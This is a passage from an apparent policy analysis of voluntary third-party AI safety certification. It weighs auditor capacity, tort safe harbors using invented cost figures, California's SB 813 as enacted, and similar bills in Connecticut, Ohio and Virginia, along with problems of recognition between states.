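Access varies a good deal. Apollo will see selected unreleased models, training data and flagged behavior. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

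Most people with the right experience have ties to the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but that an Anthropic employee had recently moved there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are fair, and an agency would have to recruit from the same field.

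Larger commercial firms would bring more staff but might not have the right methods. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect questions such as how often a model creates security flaws in software.

The field also has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to help create one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the paper, founded the think tank AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that it wants to make outside auditing "effective and universal". AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to an Allmind summary of Fortune's report on the launch. Its target was $13 million, to pay for 14 staff over two years. Fathom is among its donors.

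The shortage of experts is a particular problem for a competitive market because three fully staffed certifiers would need about three times as many experts as one fully staffed agency. Higher private salaries might attract more people into the field, but training them would take time.

### Whether government should do the checking first

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, concludes that government should do the checking first. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that a private market for independent checks does not yet exist and will probably take time to develop. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, gives a detailed plan for developing one.

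ARI separates two questions that private governance tends to combine. The first is whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, a technical question that government could eventually delegate. The second is whether the framework is good enough, which government would always decide itself because the answer shapes public policy.

The checking of compliance could then shift in three phases:

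1. Government examines every covered developer.
2. Government and an IVO both examine each developer. The developer selects the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine each developer, which selects one of them. Government assigns the other.

The shift would happen separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks, and only after an official had certified that enough accredited IVOs could handle it. Government would keep doing some examinations in every phase so that its staff kept their skills and could check the IVOs' work. ARI expects that government would bring in IVOs for "volume, not competence", which contradicts the claim that private bodies are needed for their expertise.

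Hadfield and Clark's proposal suggests the reply that licensing creates the market. They expect that a deadline like the one in their biological weapons example would help nonprofits attract donations to expand, or lead them to become companies and raise investment. ARI's plan, by contrast, would bring IVOs no business until they had enough capacity, and investors have little reason to pay for capacity before there are customers.

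Recent events give the reply some support. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, so there is now some demand for them. But the companies can largely set the terms, and the auditors don't need a license. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, although her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules. The reply is also more convincing for Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market than for opt-in certification, which a developer can decline to buy.

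ARI is right that private bodies cannot yet do this work alone. But its plan to begin with government alone needs dedicated funding and special hiring powers that Congress might not provide. Joint examination looks like a better starting point, because IVOs would gain customers and experience while government examiners checked their findings.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Better technical knowledge would not fix the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe, because how much risk to accept depends on what people value. A safeguard that stops more cyberattacks may also stop a hospital's engineers from using a model to find flaws in their own network. Ball himself says that weighing one group's interests against society's is a political task for legislatures, not technical agencies. The same reasoning counts against letting certifiers decide how much risk is acceptable.

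Hadfield and Clark, like Fathom, would have government set the outcome and leave only the method to private bodies. This answers the objection only if the outcome is precise enough to limit the certifier's choices. Suppose a legislature requires that models pose "a low risk of helping anyone carry out a serious cyberattack". Keel, the invented certifier in the earlier example, has to turn this phrase into a test with a pass mark. It must decide at least four things:

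- **The attacker.** A model that adds nothing to an expert's abilities may help a novice a great deal.
- **The comparison.** If 10 out of 100 novices succeed with a search engine and 16 succeed with the model, Keel could describe the increase as 6 percentage points or as 60 percent.
- **The meaning of success.** Keel could count only a complete attack on a well-defended network, or any step that would save an attacker time.
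- **The number of attempts.** A real attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose Keel's testers obtain a working attack in 1 percent of attempts. If Keel's pass mark is 1 percent per attempt, the model passes. But if each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

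Keel could instead require that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts be no more than 5 percent. Only about 0.05 percent of single attempts could then succeed, which is roughly twenty times stricter. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model meets this standard, Keel would need about 5,800 attempts without a success, compared with about 300 for the looser one.

Either mark could count as "low risk". Keel's engineers can calculate the consequences of each, but they have no special authority to choose between them. Real evaluators face similar choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results.

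Precise public standards work well for some products. Hadfield and Clark cite a Canadian rule for soft toys, under which a toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and then burns five inches in seven seconds or less. Officials can set such a limit because they understand how a burning toy injures a child. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to convert a model's score on a hacking test into an expected number of attacks.

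A legislature could still narrow Keel's discretion by specifying the attacker and the comparison. It could also require certifiers to publish their pass marks with reasons, and let the commission reject a mark before it takes effect. Ball's commission could not routinely reject marks, because he denies it broad rulemaking power. Giving it that power would do much to answer the democratic objection, but each review would slow certifiers down, and their speed is one of the main reasons for having them.

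## Why a developer would choose to be certified

An opt-in standard has no effect unless developers agree to meet it. Certification costs money, can delay a release and lets outsiders see a company's weaknesses, so developers will want something in return. In Ball's framework, the main benefit is the safe harbor from tort claims over customer misuse.

Ball sees the safe harbor as more than an inducement because he thinks courts are a poor place to settle these claims anyway. The public would lose little by offering it if he is right, but if he is wrong, injured people would lose compensation in order to get developers to participate.

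### The case for relief from tort claims

Ball expects tort law to work reasonably well for most uses of AI, because judges can adapt it as harms appear. But he opposes suing a developer over what a customer did with its model.

Ball compares AI mainly to the telephone network, the power grid and the railroads. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay for a fire started by its badly maintained line, but not for a crime that a customer commits using electricity. Ball expects AI to become a similar platform, with most other technology built on it. Developers who had to pay for misuse would then pay for a large share of everything that goes wrong in society.

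But a phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model may write them. A developer can train its model to refuse and can monitor for suspicious requests, and Ball includes both among the safeguards he wants to encourage. He also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Those companies are protected from lawsuits, but they are also subject to mandatory rules.

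Ball next considers foreseeability, because a court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. People can misuse a railroad in a limited number of ways, but they use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of a human-level model is foreseeable in some sense. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and starts selling the water. The business would soon fail if the seller were liable for everything anyone did with that intelligence.

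Foreseeability is only one part of a negligence claim, so the seller would still owe nothing for crimes that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The harder case is a seller who knows that a cheap filter would stop some customers from becoming poisoners and doesn't install it. The thought experiment gives no reason why that seller should pay nothing.

Ball is more persuasive about uncertainty. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first real standards for frontier developers, and those standards would cover only the subjects that happened to be litigated. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a precedent that other courts can follow. Awards for similar injuries have varied widely. In the 1980s, day care providers and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy liability insurance because nobody could predict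 what courts would do. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American AI companies back by months in their competition with China.

Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The example is awkward for him because the vaccine program limits lawsuits but pays injured people from a federal fund, while his safe harbor takes away the lawsuit without providing a fund. Legislators could add one and charge certified developers for it, which would answer much of the objection on behalf of victims.

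Ball also worries that people sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese startup marketed an AI agent called Manus, which ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had injured someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it played only a small part in the injury. The risk is real, but the injured person would still have had to prove that Anthropic was careless.

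The developer may also be in the best position to prevent the harm. Ball makes this point when he criticizes laws that regulate only the users of AI. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police could not keep up, and the developer could do more by changing the model. He concludes that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the cost of such harm. Under his scheme, certified developers would bear it by meeting a certifier's standards instead of paying damages.

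Ball argues that developers of open-weight models would in effect face strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful they were, because a closed model could always have had stronger safeguards. A court could instead weigh the benefits of an open release against the danger, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model could not predict how a jury would weigh them.

### A reward that depends on the threat of lawsuits

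If courts dismiss nearly every misuse claim, a safe harbor from those claims is worth little and few developers will pay for it. If the claims often succeed, the safe harbor is worth more, but it weakens the financial reason developers already have to prevent misuse.

Ball's argument can still hold despite the paradox if companies that expect unpredictable verdicts pay a great deal for lawsuits without learning which precautions to take. A clear standard could then save them money and make their models safer. Frontier AI companies may be in this position, but courts have decided too few cases for anyone to know. The best-known suit so far, the Florida case against Character Technologies, concerns harm to a user. Ball's safe harbor covers misuse by users, so it would probably not have protected the company.

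Ball has since taken a more favorable view of the common law, the judge-made law that includes most tort rules. This weakens his original argument considerably. When he thought courts would handle misuse claims badly, he could argue that the safe harbor both improved the law and attracted developers. If courts can handle the claims tolerably well, the safe harbor only attracts developers, and legislators have to ask whether certifiers would prevent enough harm to justify shielding developers from those claims. The change also strengthens the case for milder protections that leave the final decision to a court.

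### What different rewards are worth

Legislators could offer any of the following, from strongest to weakest:

- **A full safe harbor.** This is Ball's main proposal.
- **A safe harbor up to a limit.** With a limit such as Ball's $500 million, he notes, a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any trial, because the safe harbor is supposed to avoid trials.
- **A rebuttable presumption.** The case continues, but the developer starts with an advantage.
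- **Use as evidence.** The developer can tell the court about its certification or audit, and the court decides how much it matters.
- **Reputation alone.** Ball expects developers to seek contracts with large companies, especially in regulated industries, and thinks a quasi-official certificate could matter more to them than an ordinary fine.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer from earlier, would spend $15 million a year on certification, including fees, staff time and extra safeguards. It expects three kinds of misuse claim and assumes it would lose all of them in court. It could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt.

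| Event | Chance in a year | Total damages | Average damages per year | Average cost to Tamarack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse suits | Certain | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| A major cyberattack | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| A catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

Tamarack's expected liability is therefore $50 million a year. It gains from certification if

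*s × r × L + B > C*

where *L* is its expected liability, *r* is the share of that liability that the protection removes, *s* is the share that arises in states offering the protection, *B* is any extra profit from a better reputation, and *C* is the cost of certification. The next table sets *B* at zero. It also assumes that a rebuttable presumption would remove a fifth of Tamarack's liability and that evidence of an audit would remove a twentieth. Nobody has measured these effects.

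| Reward | Liability avoided per year | Result after paying $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbor in every state | $50 million | Gain of $35 million |
| Safe harbor below $500 million in every state | $20 million | Gain of $5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption in every state | $10 million | Loss of $5 million |
| Use as evidence in every state | $2.5 million | Loss of $12.5 million |
| Full safe harbor in one state with 12 percent of the liability | $6 million | Loss of $9 million |
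| Reputation alone | None | Loss of $15 million |

On these numbers, Tamarack would join for either kind of safe harbor if every state offered it, but not for anything weaker. If reputation were the only reward, certification would have to bring in $15 million of extra profit, which at a 10% profit margin would take $150 million of additional sales.

A single state has trouble offering enough protection to justify certification, because Tamarack would pay almost the full cost but be protected from only some of its lawsuits. To break even, it would need protection in states that account for 30 percent of its expected liability with a full safe harbor, or 75 percent with the $500 million limit. The first state to adopt the scheme will therefore probably attract few developers unless it is very large or other states follow quickly.

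Bankruptcy also affects the choice, because Tamarack could pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion in damage a catastrophe would cause. It has little reason to buy protection against the rest. If it could pay in full, its expected liability would be $140 million a year, and the rebuttable presumption would save it $28 million instead of $10 million. It would then join. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay what it might owe. Tort law and exemptions from it both influence such a company less, and they influence it least for the worst disasters.

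A reward that attracts Tamarack may still leave the people its models injure worse off. Suppose the safeguards required for certification reduce all three kinds of harm by a quarter, from an average of $140 million a year to $105 million. Without certification, Tamarack pays $50 million of the damage and victims as a group bear the other $90 million. With a full safe harbor, victims bear all $105 million, which is $15 million more than before even though there is less harm.

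The waste in tort cases that Ball describes can reverse that result. If victims receive only half of what Tamarack pays, they bear $115 million in losses without certification and $105 million with it. The case for a full safe harbor therefore depends on how much harm certifiers prevent and how much of a typical award reaches the injured person. Even if victims are better off as a group, a person injured by a certified model can receive no compensation.

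### California's SB 813

SB 813 tested how much protection California legislators would grant. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. On March 26 he replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would license certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). Fathom sponsored the bill and considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become an MRO.

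#### From immunity to a presumption

The March version gave defendants an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the claim is otherwise sound. A defendant only had to show that the model or application was certified by an MRO when the injury occurred. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "near total immunity" from claims for personal injury and property damage.

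It went well beyond Ball's proposal by covering every kind of injury, including those unrelated to customer misuse, and by protecting deployers and users as well as developers. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless company would have kept its protection.

The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also thought deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about one might later help prove intent. It expected certified developers to do little beyond what their certifier required. These are strong objections to the March text, though Ball's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence would answer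 some of them.

The bill's supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. A group of academics and other experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that legal clarity would help people to trust and adopt it. Opposition came from two directions:

- **Consumer and public interest groups** objected to the immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer could already tell a court that it had met an MRO's standards. If the standards were good, it didn't need immunity, and if they were poor, it didn't deserve it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two allied groups preferred compulsory regulation.
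- **Business groups** objected to the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had enough technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO. Both disliked the limits on industry's role in the MROs.

The business groups opposed the bill even though their members stood to gain broad immunity, which is a warning for the whole approach. A trade association's view does not show what a single frontier developer would have done, but the offer clearly did not win the industry's support.

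McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29. Under the May version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The injured person could overcome this presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The May version no longer protected deployers and users.

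This reward was very small, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness and a presumption that gives way to contrary evidence adds little to that. It might have impressed a jury or helped a developer end a weak case early. A stronger version could have required the injured person to produce especially convincing evidence. The appropriations committee stopped the bill on May 23, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records, after its staff warned of unknown and possibly significant costs for the courts and the state justice department.

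#### From a presumption to a line about evidence

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, replacing the attorney general with a new state commission and MROs with IVOs. The official summary on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* no longer mentions the presumption or any other effect on lawsuits. The Senate passed this version 31–7. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom still praised the bill for "legal risk mitigation", while TechNet complained that it "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had a point, since a developer would have gained little from the bill except a better reputation.

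By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the consumer lawyers and their allies no longer appeared among the bill's registered opponents. Supporters now included Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that liked having the state set outcomes and independent experts verify them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because a commission could update standards that would soon be outdated if written into a statute.

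TechNet remained opposed, saying California's standards would add to a patchwork. The Chamber of Commerce wanted changes because it doubted that a seven-member commission could understand every industry that uses AI. Dropping the immunity probably did much to win over public interest groups, although the bill had also changed in other ways. The change did not satisfy the business groups, which had opposed the bill when it included the immunity.

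The July committee also added a sentence about how courts should treat audits. In August, legislators removed the commission and gave its work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the final bill 67–6, the Senate agreed with no votes against, and Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

| Version | Who licenses certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats injury and property claims, except over intentional misconduct |
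| May 2025 | Attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New commission | None stated |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Makes an audit relevant evidence |

#### What a verified developer gets

Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of an AI system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from that system. A developer can therefore present the audit without arguing over whether it is relevant, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The text gives a verified developer no immunity and no presumption.

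Even this modest benefit has limits:

- The sentence applies to an audit that someone has performed, whether or not the developer did well. An injured person could use a critical audit against the developer.
- It does not require the auditor to be an IVO. A developer that hires another auditor and uses an identified standard appears to get the same benefit.
- The consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence. If they were right, the law mostly confirms existing practice.

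Developers also cannot be held liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law, but this protection applies whether or not they seek verification. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse the models that IVOs examine. The law lets the state recognize qualified assessors, who sell their services to whoever wants them, but it does not provide for a certificate.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and effective January 1. But the agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO, so developers may have to wait another year before they can hire one.

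California's law would be worth very little to Tamarack. If the state accounts for 12 percent of its expected liability and an audit removes 5 percent of that share, Tamarack saves $300,000 a year, against a cost of $15 million. A developer might still want an assessment to please customers or to prepare for a compulsory audit elsewhere. Connecticut has also chosen an evidentiary benefit, so this modest reward now has the most support among states that have acted.

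SB 813 became easier to pass as the legal benefit it offered certified developers shrank. This is good for injured people, who keep their right to sue, but it leaves California with a voluntary scheme that developers have almost no legal reason to join.

### Demand from insurers and buyers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organization that tests products for safety, built a large business without offering manufacturers immunity from lawsuits by people their products injured. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Electric lighting was spreading quickly, and insurers, who had to pay for fires caused by faulty equipment, wanted to know which equipment was safe enough to cover. Manufacturers submitted their products because buyers and retailers came to look for the UL mark, and many local electrical codes later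 required tested equipment.

The example supports Ball's point about reputation, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that trust from customers and government purchasers could be reward enough. But the demand for UL's tests came from people who would bear the losses themselves. A shop owner who bought a faulty lamp could lose the shop, and the insurer would have to pay for it. When a criminal uses Tamarack's model to attack a hospital, Tamarack's other customers lose nothing. A bank choosing a model will care much more about whether it leaks account details or makes mistakes than about whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. Reputation therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to make reliable products than to prevent misuse that harms outsiders.

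Insurers could fill part of that gap. A company that insures Tamarack against lawsuits would have to pay the hospital, so it might require certification or charge Tamarack less if it were certified. Insurers would find AI harder to judge than electrical equipment, because they have few past disasters to help them estimate the risk of a catastrophe. They would also cap their payouts, and some developers might go without insurance unless a law required it.

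This source of demand also depends on the developer being liable. Under a full safe harbor, the hospital's claim would fail and the insurer would owe nothing, so the insurer would have little reason to care how well Tamarack prevented misuse. A legislature that hopes insurers will do for AI what they did for electrical equipment therefore has to leave most tort liability in place.

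## Whether certification avoids a patchwork of state rules

A certificate is worth much more to a developer if it counts in many states. With the invented figures used earlier, Tamarack would lose money on certification unless states accounting for at least 30 percent of its expected liability offered a full safe harbor. Supporters of private governance think certificates can work across the country without Congress acting first. If they are wrong, each state that adopts certification adds another program for developers to deal with.

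### Fathom's argument

In its 2025 paper on the moratorium, Fathom called the choice between "preemption and patchwork" a false one. It took the danger of a patchwork seriously, especially for small developers that cannot afford teams of compliance lawyers. Its argument that certification avoids the danger runs roughly as follows:

1. Certifiers are private organizations, so they can work in every state.
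2. Each state runs its own process but recognizes the outcomes and standards set in other states, as with driver's licenses and many professional licenses.
3. A developer can therefore use one audit in many states.
4. If Congress later wants a national system, a federal body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can take over setting the goals and approving the certifiers.

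Ball also expects certifiers to operate across state lines, which he thinks would let states respond to voters without creating a compliance patchwork. But he would prefer Congress to enact the scheme, since otherwise, he writes, some states would have private governance with a safe harbor while others kept ordinary tort law or tried something else. That is a large concession, because the main reward he offers developers is relief from tort claims, and tort law varies considerably from state to state.

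### Why recognition takes legislation

Certifiers can easily work in several states. Keel, the hypothetical certifier, could test Tamarack's model once and send the same report to customers in Ohio and Texas. Keel's license is harder to transfer, because a state that rewards developers for using licensed certifiers normally counts only those it has licensed itself.

Fathom's comparison with driver's licenses leaves out how recognition works. Ohio lets a visitor from Connecticut drive because Ohio law allows it, and other states have made the same choice. The visitor still has to obey Ohio's speed limits, and someone hurt in a crash there can usually sue under Ohio law. A driver's license gives permission to drive but doesn't protect the driver from lawsuits. Developers can already sell their models in every state, so they would want other states to recognize their protection from lawsuits.

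Professional licenses are a closer match, but they often transfer only after a second application. Engineers and land surveyors with a comparable license from elsewhere have an easier route to a Connecticut license, but they still need one. The bill that created Connecticut's certification pilot raises their fee from $190 to $380, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

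States could recognize each other's certifiers by statute or authorize an agency to do so. If ten states each decided separately about the other nine, they would make 90 decisions. If they instead joined a compact, a single agreement that each state adopts by passing the same law, they would make only ten decisions, one per state.

Recognition also makes certifiers less accountable to local voters. If Connecticut had to accept every Ohio license, an Ohio official would help decide how much risk people in Connecticut bear. Supporters of preemption complain that the strictest state now sets the rules for everyone, but under automatic recognition the most lenient state could set them, because developers would have a reason to get their certificates there. Connecticut could accept only licenses that met its own minimum standard, but reviewing other states' decisions would bring back some of the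 duplication.

### What the states have done

Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reported certification bills in at least four states. The four measures below would do quite different things, though the differences tend to be unclear from press releases.

#### Virginia

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The bill passed 84–14 and 40–0, and Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had become the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. The act gives the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until November 1, 2026 to report. The commission must consider the cost, the available ways to measure risk and the methods other states use, but it has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Virginia has therefore not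 authorized anyone to verify a model, and developers gain nothing from the act.

#### Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly went further in May 2026 with *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which includes a pilot program running from October 2027 to the end of March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models, but it has to run the program "within available appropriations", so the section creating it guarantees no new money.

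Under the act, each IVO applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with the measurements and targets it will use. This is a larger role than Fathom described, in which the state sets safety goals and IVOs check whether products meet them. The department can reject an application, but it does not have to set a common goal. Connecticut could therefore end up with a small patchwork of its own, with five definitions of acceptable risk.

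A verified developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, provided the harm involves a risk that the state approved the IVO to verify. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

The only provision on other states' certifiers requires the department to review similar laws elsewhere by the end of 2028 and recommend legislation on reciprocity, meaning mutual recognition between states, where it would be useful. Connecticut's legislature could hardly act on that advice before 2029, and the pilot ends two years later.

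#### Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify AI models and applications against specific risks, such as cyberattacks. If a verified model then caused an injury of that kind, the court would give its developer a "rebuttable presumption against liability".

That phrase makes the protection sound milder than it is. To overcome the presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. The evidence would have to show that the defendant's conduct contributed to the injury and fell into one of six categories:

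- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtaining the verification through false or incomplete information
- breaking a commitment to the IVO
- failing to meet a condition of the verification
- withholding information that the IVO required, such as a newly discovered risk
- ignoring a correction that the IVO ordered

Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so the bill is closer to a full safe harbor than to the weak presumption California considered in May 2025. It also goes beyond Ball's safe harbor in one respect, because it isn't limited to claims over customers' misuse.

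Only an IVO licensed by Ohio's attorney general could give a developer this protection, and the bill does not provide for recognizing other states' licenses. A license applicant must describe how it will coordinate with federal and state authorities, but that does not make another state's certificate valid in Ohio.

State representative Ty Mathews introduced Ohio's House Bill 628 on December 11, 2025, according to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff. As of September, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page listed three committee hearings in March 2026 and none since. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favor, whereas California's chamber had opposed SB 813 even when that bill offered broad immunity. The Ohio bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

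#### The four measures compared

The table adds California's SB 813, which offers only an evidentiary benefit.

| State | Who approves certifiers | What they assess | What a developer gains | Recognition of other states' certifiers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing | None; the study had to consider other states' practices | Study ordered in April 2026 |
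| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection | Models, for injury, property damage, privacy and other harms | Evidence in some private lawsuits | None; recommendations due by the end of 2028 | Passed in May 2026; pilot starts in October 2027 |
| Ohio | Attorney general | Models and applications, for injury and property damage | Strong presumption against liability | None | In committee as of September 2026 |
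| California | Government Operations Agency | Risks of AI systems and models | Audit counts as relevant evidence | None; the agency should limit duplicate work where practicable | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |

California comes closest to letting the same work count in several states. Under the text on GovBuddy, the agency must try to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. This could reduce Keel's paperwork when it applies to become a California IVO, but Keel would not qualify automatically.

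Starting January 1, 2029, another new California law will allow only auditors on a state registry to carry out certain audits related to compliance with California law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor approved by Connecticut would therefore still have to register in California to do that work.

### A developer certified in Ohio and sued in Texas

Suppose Ohio has passed HB 628 and Texas has no similar law. Keel is licensed in Ohio to verify safeguards against cyberattacks, and Tamarack's main model passes its review. A criminal then uses the model to attack one hospital in Columbus and another in Dallas on the same night. The attacks destroy $4 million of equipment at each hospital, and each sues Tamarack in its own state for carelessly failing to prevent the misuse.

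Ohio's presumption applies to the Columbus hospital's case because Keel had verified the model against this kind of risk and the verification was in force on the night of the attack. The hospital loses if it can prove only ordinary carelessness.

The Dallas court first has to decide which state's law applies (choice of law). Texas courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which for an injury is usually the state where it happened. The hospital and its equipment are in Texas, so the court will almost certainly apply Texas law. The hospital would then have to show only that Tamarack was probably careless and that its carelessness caused the damage. Tamarack could offer Keel's verification as evidence that it took care, but Ohio's presumption would not protect it.

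Tamarack could therefore win in Columbus and owe $4 million in Dallas over the same attack on the same night. It has few ways around this:

- **Its contracts.** Tamarack's terms of service can select Ohio law for disputes with customers, but the Dallas hospital is not a customer and never agreed to them.
- **The Constitution.** Texas generally has to honor a final judgment from an Ohio court. The Constitution rarely makes a Texas court apply an Ohio statute to damage in Texas.
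- **A different court.** If the Dallas hospital sued in Ohio instead, the court might well apply Texas law anyway, because Ohio courts also usually start with the law of the place where the injury happened.

The two states could also treat Keel's license differently. Ohio's bill requires the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general can let the IVO fix the problem first. Connecticut's commissioner has discretion over revocation, and the provision on harm applies only if the incident reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Keel could therefore lose its Ohio license over the attack but keep an approval in Connecticut. Tamarack would then have no protection in Ohio against claims over later injuries unless another licensed IVO verified its model.

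The standards could also come to differ between states. An Ohio IVO could start using a new test as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject it. If Keel introduced the same test in both states and only Ohio rejected it, Keel would have to run two versions. Better communication between officials might prevent this, but none of the four measures gives one state's decision any force in another.

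### Duties that certification leaves in place

So far, certification adds to developers' other state duties rather than replacing them. Pluribus News reported that supporters were promoting certification as an alternative to state regulation of AI developers and deployers. But according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Connecticut also adopted SB 5, which regulates frontier developers and adds rules on chatbots and young users. A developer certified in Connecticut would still have to comply with SB 5.

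Fathom accepts much of this. Its 2025 paper left state and federal governments free to regulate deepfakes, privacy and algorithmic bias separately. Rules on those subjects make up a good part of what companies call a patchwork, so the scheme could not remove all of it. Certification could still reduce duplicate safety testing if states accepted it in place of some of their own requirements.

States already have a model for such a substitution. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes provisions in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois that would work like this:

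1. A state agency identifies a federal rule at least roughly as strict as the state's own.
2. The developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal rule.
3. The state treats the developer as meeting the matching state requirement for as long as it complies.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

California and New York let developers substitute compliance with federal rules for state requirements only when reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and outside audits. These provisions don't recognize other states' rules, so they don't reduce developers' compliance work until suitable federal rules exist. States could recognize each other's requirements in the same way, for example by letting a developer submit one incident report for all three states.

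### The fragmentation objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, thinks state certification will make the patchwork worse. BSA (2026) said in August that California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate system that "adds fragmentation". In a letter to McNerney eleven days later, BSA gave five reasons for opposing the bill. It argued, for instance, that a state program was premature while auditing methods were still developing, and that the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs were competent. Two of its other reasons matter most for the patchwork:

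- **Standards.** BSA wanted California to build on national and international standards. The state's agency would have to consider them but not follow them, so its criteria could make California an outlier.
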